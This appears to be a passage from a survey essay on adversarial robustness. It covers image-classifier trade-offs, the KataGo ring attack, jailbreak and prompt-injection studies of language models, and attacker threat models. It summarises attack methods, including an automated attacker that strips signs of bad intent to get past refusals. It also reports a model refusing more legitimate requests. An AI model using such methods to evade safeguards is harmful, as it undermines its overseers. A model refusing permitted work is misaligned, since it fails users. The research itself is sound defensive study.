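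In the dataset with 10,000 weak features, the two results are compatible for another reason. They measure distance differently. For normally distributed features with variance 1, the isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier has a 0.13% error rate, the median straight-line distance from an input to the nearest error is at most 3.0. The classifier that averages the weak features reaches exactly that limit, because its errors fill a half-space.

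| Classifier | Error rate | Typical straight-line distance to the boundary | Typical change per feature needed to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the weak features | 0.13% | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| Uses only the reliable feature | 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the attacker is limited by straight-line distance, the more accurate classifier is also harder to fool, as supporters of the generalisation view would expect. An attacker who can move each input a distance of 1.1 can reverse every right answer of the second classifier, while the first, more accurate one still gets 97% of attacked inputs right. The trade-off appears when the attacker can change each feature by up to a fixed amount, because 10,000 changes of 0.06 add up to a straight-line distance of 6, twice the typical distance to the boundary. So whether accuracy and robustness conflict on this dataset depends on the threat model.

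### Are image classes too close together?

The artificial classes overlap, since even the best classifier makes some errors. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether image classes also overlap. For each training image in four datasets, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any colour value.

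| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. The figures for it and for SVHN leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.)

If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate, even when an attacker moves inputs by less than r. A moved input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification. They add that the limit of Tsipras and colleagues applies only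 when an attack can shift the weak features from one class's average to the other's.

This is a good answer to the claim that image classes overlap, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, and a classifier has to handle every image that could belong to each class. Two CIFAR-10 pictures also count as far apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs a lot, so we should expect few pairs to be close. The human tests by Bartoldson's team suggest that an attack of the usual size can sometimes change what a picture shows, even though no two pictures from different classes in the datasets are that close together.

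As Pal and colleagues acknowledged, a robust classifier may also exist even when ordinary training doesn't find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of datasets for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists. The sign of one coordinate always gives the right label, so an ordinary learner soon finds a simple rule with 100% test accuracy. The robust classifier ignores that coordinate and computes the label from other features, after rounding them to cancel any small change. The relationship between those features and the label varies from dataset to dataset, and learning it takes more data.

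Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when training stops them from using those features. The relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that networks can learn a good deal from such features in real photographs.

Yang and colleagues' experiments point to poor generalisation as the immediate cause. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of attacked test images. They tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training. It worked best with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions for clean and attacked copies of an image. On SVHN, dropout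 raised one TRADES network's accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack and from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images. The gains with TRADES were smaller on CIFAR-10, and dropout did not help standard adversarial training there, where accuracy under attack went from 43.5% to 43.1%.

Tools from ordinary machine learning can improve adversarial training, but they did not replace it. On SVHN, ordinary training with dropout left accuracy under attack at 1.5%.

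### How more data lowers the price

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) start from people's ability to classify pictures robustly, as Pal and colleagues do. They reason that if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the loss of accuracy on clean images must come from learning with limited data. They find that extra training examples can increase ordinary error even when every label is correct.

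Suppose, for example, that the right output is x₁ + x₃, so the true weights on three inputs are 1, 0 and 1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and a learner that picks the smallest chooses 0, 0 and 1. If the example (1, 1, 0), with correct output 1, is added, the smallest weights that fit both are ½, ½ and 1. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by ½.

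The new example can lower or raise the average squared error, depending on how much each input varies. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 9, the error rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5. Adversarial training likewise adds many correct examples close to the training images, and a network may get the broader pattern wrong when it fits them.

The remedy they study, robust self-training, uses images without labels. An ordinary network first labels them, and a second network then has adversarial training on both the original images and the newly labelled ones. For linear problems with no noise in the labels, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off, provided there are enough unlabelled examples. They also tried it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images and changes of up to 8/255:

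| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The second row is the most direct evidence here on whether better generalisation can replace adversarial training. Half a million extra images cut the ordinary error rate by a quarter but did not improve robustness. When combined with adversarial training, the same images raised accuracy under attack by 13 points and recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on clean images.

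Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. By Goodfellow's formula for expected accuracy, standard adversarial training beats ordinary training in this table only if attackers supply at least 15% of the inputs. With the extra images, the threshold falls to 5.6%, which is still a lot for most uses. Yang and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which will rarely encounter a tampered street sign and may be safer with the more accurate network.

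Studies differ on how the amount of training data affects the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they had more. Raghunathan's team found that the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Min and colleagues offer a possible theoretical explanation for both results. In their analysis, when attacks are too weak to change the right answer, the accuracy loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

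Some kinds of adversarial training do not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network against small shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees, accuracy under the worst of these rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Rotated pictures resemble photographs that someone might take, so training on them may also help with ordinary test images.

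Some of the usual loss of clean accuracy may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training images that an attack a tenth of the usual size could push over the decision boundary. Reducing the attack on these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness and, with a suitable setting, improved its clean accuracy. Reducing the attack on all the other images badly damaged robustness. The team built a training method on this finding and report that it balances clean and robust accuracy better than 14 earlier methods.

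### Better in noise and blur, worse in fog

Adversarial training also changes how accurately a network classifies accidentally damaged images. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of each corruption. AutoAugment is a mixture of image alterations chosen to improve accuracy on clean images.

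| Test images | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training does the most damage when the corruption is severe. In Ford and colleagues' detailed results, it cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% at the strongest contrast setting and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog. Some later accounts mistakenly attribute the first pair of figures to fog.

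Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting images into waves. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share of fine detail than a photograph does. Blur removes fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly alter the broad pattern. If adversarial training and training on noise both teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern, they should help with noise and blur but hurt with fog.

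To test this, the team added noise of a fixed total size but confined it to chosen frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the others when the noise was in only the very lowest frequencies, but it did far worse than both when the noise was in the high frequencies. The explanation has limits, because the fog-like noise that Gilmer mentioned in the talk had the same mix of frequencies as real fog, yet training on it lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. The team suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but cannot easily ignore the low frequencies, because they carry most of what a photograph shows.

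Removing fine detail, which is carried by high frequencies, from every picture does not stop attacks. Small changes at almost any frequency could make the ordinary network err, so an attacker who can't use high frequencies can use the others. Attacks on the adversarially trained network already worked mainly through low frequencies.

Whether adversarial training makes a network more robust overall depends on how one averages the results. The adversarially trained network's average accuracy over the 15 corruptions was nearly four percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. But it was 8% worse on a score that divides its error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averages the ratios, because it made many more errors on corruptions that the ordinary network handled well. On brightened images, for instance, the error rate rose from 5% to 13%.

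AutoAugment had the best average, improved on ordinary training for all but one corruption, and raised clean accuracy. These results support the generalisation view for accidental damage, because a method designed for ordinary accuracy beat one designed against attacks.

### Attacks left out of training

A network trained against one kind of change may have little protection against another. Suppose an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 picture a straight-line distance of up to 0.5, the limit RobustBench uses for this type of attack. The attacker could use the whole distance by changing four colour values by 0.25 each. That is about eight times the limit of 8/255 per value used to train a typical adversarially trained network, so the altered picture lies well outside the region that its training covered.

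Experiments confirm that protection against one type of attack transfers poorly to others. *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap in accuracy of 23.5 percentage points between types of attack across ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. A headline figure such as 66% can therefore mislead anyone whose attackers are not limited to the attacks the benchmark allows. Ford and colleagues note that slightly larger changes of the same type can also cause problems for Mądry and colleagues' method.

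Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Generalist++* that when a network is trained on several kinds of attack at once, becoming more robust to one kind typically makes it less robust to another. Their method trains separate copies of a network, one on clean images and one on each type of attack. It regularly averages the copies' parameters and restarts each copy from the average. They report a better balance than with joint training, without enlarging the network. A designer still has to choose the attacks in advance.

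*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examined what helps image networks withstand changes they were not trained against. The researchers took 40 pretrained networks, trained them further against limited per-pixel changes on six small datasets, and tested them with three types of attack and a range of accidental corruptions, producing 7,200 measurements. When there was enough computing power for the further training, the best results often came from convolutional networks (a long-established design for images) that had been pretrained on large labelled collections without any attacks. When computing power was short, networks that had already been trained against attacks during pretraining did best.

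These results support combining the two approaches. Broad ordinary training gave the networks a better starting point, even against attacks they were not trained on, but all of them had adversarial training afterwards.

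## Whether more capable models are harder to attack

On the most hopeful version of the generalisation view, models become more robust as they become more capable. Image classifiers are a limited test of this because they do one narrow job. Language models vary much more in general ability, and some game-playing programs are far better than any person, so both are better tests of whether capability alone makes a model robust.

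### Tests that improve with capability and tests that do not

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked which safety tests mostly measure general ability. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models (language models trained to converse with users) on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After rescaling each test's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, they calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. They used this sum, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation, as a capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, scored 4.85, while a model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

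For every safety test, Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on the test, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates about as strongly with capability measures little that the capability tests do not. For image models, the team measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

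Three of the tests in the table use jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In every row, a positive correlation means more capable models did better.

| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that image models find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions that fooled leading models of the time | 81.5% |
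| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, swapped words and paraphrases | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks with stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found by following a model's gradients | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Photographs attacked with changes of up to 8/255 | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |

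ImageNet-A and ANLI are collections of older models' mistakes. A better model makes different mistakes. A fixed test can show that the old ones are gone, but it involves no search for new ones, so over time it becomes an ordinary test with difficult questions. AdvGLUE has largely become such a test. The same language tasks without the typos and swapped words had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, so these changes hardly affected what the test measured.

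These results give the generalisation view some support. Progress on ordinary tasks has removed many errors that once seemed to need special treatment, without requiring training on ImageNet-A. But it has not made models more resistant to jailbreaks or PGD attacks.

### What the negative correlations can show

The bottom half of the table is only weak evidence that capable models are easier to attack. The PGD figure comes mostly from adversarially trained networks, many of them copies of one design trained against attacks of different strengths. Tsipras and colleagues found that training against a stronger attack lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness, so a list of such networks will tend to show a negative correlation whatever effect capability has. The ImageNet-A figure is not directly comparable because it comes from a different list of 63 networks, nearly all of them trained in ordinary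 ways.

Ren and colleagues reused jailbreak prompts made for other models instead of running a new search against each of the 26 models. The jailbreak sets were therefore fixed, as ANLI was, so staleness alone can't explain why their results differ so much from ANLI's. The difference is probably because jailbreaks test whether a model refuses, which depends heavily on how much effort its developer put into teaching it to refuse. A weak model may also fail to produce harmful help because it doesn't know the answer, and the test would count that as resistance.

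With only 26 models, a rank correlation has to be above about 39% or below about -39% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the TAP result passes that threshold, and it does so narrowly. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If five models, from least to most capable, resisted 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of attacks, the correlation would be 100%, but at least 95% of attacks on each model would still succeed.

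The figures are evidence against the claim that greater capability alone makes models more robust. If that were true of these models, the correlations between capability and robustness to jailbreaks should have been clearly positive despite the differences between developers, and none of them was.

### Larger models and larger attacks

A better experiment varies model size and keeps everything else the same. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this with Pythia, a family of ten language models with a consistent design and the same training data. They turned each model into a classifier and trained it on 20,000 examples of a task such as recognising spam. The classifiers ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family, at sizes from half a billion to 14 billion parameters.

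They attacked the models with three automated methods that add a short string to a text, and counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right beforehand. This separates a model's resistance to attack from its ability to do the task.

Larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words. For Qwen2.5, size gave some benefit on film reviews and none on spam.

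The exception was a test of whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, where every increase in size made the models harder to attack. These models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it. Their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing power overall because each round required more.

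Larger models also kept more of their protection when the attack changed slightly. Training against one attack gave models of all sizes protection against a weaker one. When the team moved the position in the text where the attack could add its string, large models kept most of their protection after a small move, while small models kept much less. After a bigger move, no model was reliably protected.

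Attackers can also spend more. Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power an attack needs for a 2% success rate, and how this rises as the developer spends more on adversarial training. If D is the developer's spending, the results roughly follow

attack cost = k · Dᵇ,

where k is a constant and b is below 1 for every model size they studied. Suppose b were 0.5. A developer who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides double their spending, then, the attacker's success rate rises.

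How bad this is for defenders also depends on the starting point. On spam, an attack on one message succeeded half the time using a millionth of the computing power used in the model's original training. After adversarial training that used only ten times as much computing power as that single attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The developer does this training once, whereas this attacker has to spend computing power again on every message.

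k also rose with model size, so for a given amount of defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. They are extrapolating from classifiers with only one kind of defence, but this is a more plausible way for capability to lead to robustness than size alone. In these experiments, training against attacks was more effective on larger models, and without it, size often gave little protection.

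### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory, should be an easy setting in which to make an AI system robust. This is because the best programs are far stronger than the best people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and learning to resist trick strategies does not have to make a program worse at the game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the opponent trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's neural network to predict its moves but could not see its parameters. Its training used just under 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. In those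 games KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it stronger than any human player.

The opponent was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose.

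KataGo lost less often when it looked further ahead, but it still lost most games. The opponent won 82% of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, for about half as long as before, and it then won 47% of games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

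Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained opponents. The first was to use later versions of KataGo, which had practised on the attack for longer. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the opponent looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to beat it. The third was to train a new program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

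| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from six different opponents. The first found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and its training took only 6% as much computing power as KataGo's. The other five used variants of the ring attack, which people find about equally easy to defend against. Nine rounds of training had made KataGo reliable against the variants it had seen, but it had not learned to defend against the ring attack in general.

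The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. The opponent that won 81% of games against the adversarially trained program won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues still think it may be possible to secure a Go program by training it against enough different attacks, but in their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to beat them.

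KataGo is the clearest counterexample to the claim that capability is enough for robustness. Supporters of the generalisation view could answer that its ability was never as general as it looked. KataGo trained by playing itself, so it rarely met the kind of position that defeats it, and its failure is a case of distribution shift. This is fair, and Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play. But it makes the generalisation view harder to apply, because KataGo had mastered the game by every usual measure. Neither its developer nor its many users had reported the weakness since its release in 2019, and it took a search aimed at KataGo to reveal this gap in its training.

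### More time to think

KataGo became harder to beat when it examined more positions. Some language models can also spend longer on a problem, by writing out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes them more robust. The researchers worked at OpenAI and used two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks and only let them reason for longer.

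In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that an attacker used to try to make them give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed strength the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests in which a model read a web page containing an attacker's instructions. With longer reasoning, the models also made fewer mistakes on images altered to fool a different model. Their accuracy on clean images rose too, so ordinary performance and robustness improved together in the image tests.

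For harmful requests, the benefit of longer reasoning depended on the attack. It helped almost steadily against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks. It made little difference against an automated attacker that learned from its failures, and that attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues put this down to unclear rules. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule but does not resolve ambiguity in the rule itself. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent from a request, so that answering it no longer clearly broke the model's policy, even though the answer might still help with the original harmful aim.

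The team also asked 40 people to find prompts that made o1-preview break its rules, without telling them how long the model was reasoning. The team collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning time, then tried them at the other four.

On average, attacks took 11.0 attempts to succeed with the shortest reasoning, about 16 at each of the three middle levels and 22.6 with the longest. Prompts found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the shortest level, 30% at the next and about 20% at the three longest. With 20 successes per level, each average is uncertain by roughly a fifth, so the differences between the middle levels mean little, but the difference between the shortest and longest is probably real. It is also modest, since even with the longest reasoning an attacker still succeeds after about 23 attempts.

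Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret, up from about 60%. On harmful requests, longer reasoning again made no clear difference. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the prompts, which told the models explicitly what to ignore or protect. This fits OpenAI's result that extra reasoning helps mainly when the rule is clear.

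They also found that longer reasoning can do harm if an attacker can read it. If each token has a probability p of revealing something it should not, the probability that a chain of L tokens does so at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If p is 1 in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, as one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning grew longer, the share of cases in which it stayed free of the attacker's planted content fell from about 90% to under 20%.

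This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a longer text has more room for any given content to appear, and a model may mention a planted instruction in order to reject it. Wu and colleagues accept that the practical risk depends on what the attacker wants. One appearance in the visible reasoning is enough if the aim is to extract a secret, but it may do no damage if the aim is to change the final answer. Hiding the reasoning does not fully protect a model that can use outside tools while it reasons, because an attacker may trigger a harmful action before the model has finished.

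Longer reasoning is the best evidence so far that a general capability can also make a model more robust. It improves ordinary performance, requires no knowledge of the attack, and works against several kinds of attack. But its benefits still depend partly on safety work, because it helps a model follow rules that someone first had to write and teach it.

### Capability and safeguards in the leading models

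By late 2026, the leading models were far more capable than those in these studies and much harder to jailbreak. Their developers had also spent heavily on safeguards, so comparing a new model with an old one cannot separate the effect of capability from that of safeguards.

Comparing different requests to the same model holds its capability constant. The research organisation FAR.AI did this in *State of Jailbreaks*. Its testers took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow range of requests about biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. FAR.AI attributes the thirtyfold difference to companies' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse. Biological questions may also be harder to answer usefully, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap this large.

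In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI likewise credits new training techniques for the greater resistance to jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower. Here again, the staleness problem makes the predecessor look worse by comparison.

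OpenAI took some precautions against this. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to make training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation and were quite different from those used in its training. A model passes that test only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts.

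The system card also covers prompt injection, in which text from a third party, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions meant to take over a model working for someone else. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, much as Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers against PGD. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,810 attacks chosen from its public competitions. The estimated probability that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

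If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, these figures would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt for Astra and 2.1% for its predecessor. In practice, some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Astra is still about three times as hard to attack by this measure, but it is not secure, because an attacker can make more than 15 attempts.

These tests cannot show how much of the improvement would have happened without the training against attacks. Astra is also a much more capable model, and it may have learned more from the same training, as the larger models of Howe and colleagues did. To find out, OpenAI would have to test a copy of Astra without that training, and it reports no such test.

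Developers also add safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. OpenAI left its production classifiers out of the jailbreak tests, so those results are about the model itself. Other claims about robustness refer to the whole system. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 as a highly capable model with safeguards that restrict its use in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. Soon after its launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied this was a real jailbreak. The article cites Anthropic's classifiers and extensive testing before release. A model may still be vulnerable to an attack that its classifiers stop.

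Newer models do not always improve on every measure. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But it also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that safety instructions in the prompt improved its handling of them. If robustness simply followed from capability, a newer model should not have done worse, and adding instructions should not have helped.

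Some safeguards also make models less useful, much as adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In cybersecurity coding tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, so this trade-off is not inevitable.

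*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an independent study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on a much larger scale. It used four families of automated attack to pursue 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, with hundreds of thousands of attempts. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judging models classified it as one. Anthropic's models resisted most attempts, but anyone willing to keep trying could still obtain harmful answers.

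### When attackers become more capable too

Attackers can use capable models too. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models and compared the success rates with the gap in ability between attacker and target. It measured ability as ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker that scores 80% has an ability of 1.39 and a target that scores 60% has an ability of 0.41, so the gap is 0.98. If the two models swapped roles, the gap would be −0.98.

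The study fitted a separate line for each target and found that the gap predicts how often jailbreaks succeed. According to the study, people are likely to become less effective at finding jailbreaks as models overtake them. The hopeful version of the generalisation view may therefore prove roughly right for human attackers with no AI help.

The evidence that better attackers succeed more often is stronger than the evidence that better targets resist more often. Each line shows the first effect for a single target, where the gap changes only when the attacker changes. Testing the second requires comparing the lines of different targets, which also differ in how much safety training they have had. If attackers use models that improve as fast as the targets do, the gap stays the same, and by this formula their success rate does too.

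## Who or what searches for the errors

Whether ordinary generalisation is enough depends partly on how hard someone or something searches for the remaining errors. An ordinary user encounters them at the error rate, μ(E), while an attacker who can follow the model's gradients searches for the nearest one. Many searches fall between these two, and some involve no attacker. For example, when developers train one AI system to earn high scores from another, the training can find mistakes in the scoring even if nobody intends it to.

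### What an attacker may send

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how freely they can choose the input.

| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that nobody could notice | No convincing case found |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
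| Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind odd cropping or a wide border, so the pirate can alter the video a great deal. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers could make only changes that people can't notice, and found no compelling example. A subtle change can help an attacker, for instance by making the attack easier to deny. But if subtle changes fail, the attacker can usually make an obvious one or start from a different picture.

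Well over fifty papers on defences had nevertheless assumed something close to the first row. They assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only by a small distance. Distance is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most pictures it is a large change by all the usual distance measures.

The standard example in those papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either would work on any classifier and take no expertise. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Jailbreaks and prompt injections against language models are a much better fit for the rows that give the attacker more freedom, because the attacker can write anything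 that still conveys the request.

It also matters whether the attacker chooses a method before or after seeing the model. A method chosen beforehand produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples and train on them, which turns the problem into ordinary generalisation to a new kind of data. If the attacker can study the finished model, each new model leads to a new distribution of attacks, and samples from attacks on earlier models may be of little use.

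To test a good defence against a less restricted attacker, the team attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The attacker could change the background freely, except for pixels within two steps of a bright part of the digit. Accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and tried new lines until one worked. It required no knowledge of the network or its training data and took a median of six tries.

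If every line had the same chance of success, that chance would be between 11% and 13%. A broader ordinary test, using a few dozen digits with lines through them, would have exposed a weakness that years of narrow worst-case testing had missed, much as supporters of the generalisation view would predict. Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing models on kinds of change left out of training. They consider this more reliable than trying to measure the worst case, though they don't expect it to stop an intelligent attacker.

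An attacker with more freedom or knowledge can always copy a weaker one, so a defence should never do better against the stronger attacker. If a paper reports that it does, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", the stronger attack was badly run.

### Waiting for an ordinary error

The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because each made some errors on its test set. Many defences made the attack easier by lowering ordinary accuracy. An attacker sending random clean images to Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks would need about 13 tries on average to fool the network with ordinary training and 5 to fool the one trained to resist changes of up to 8/255.

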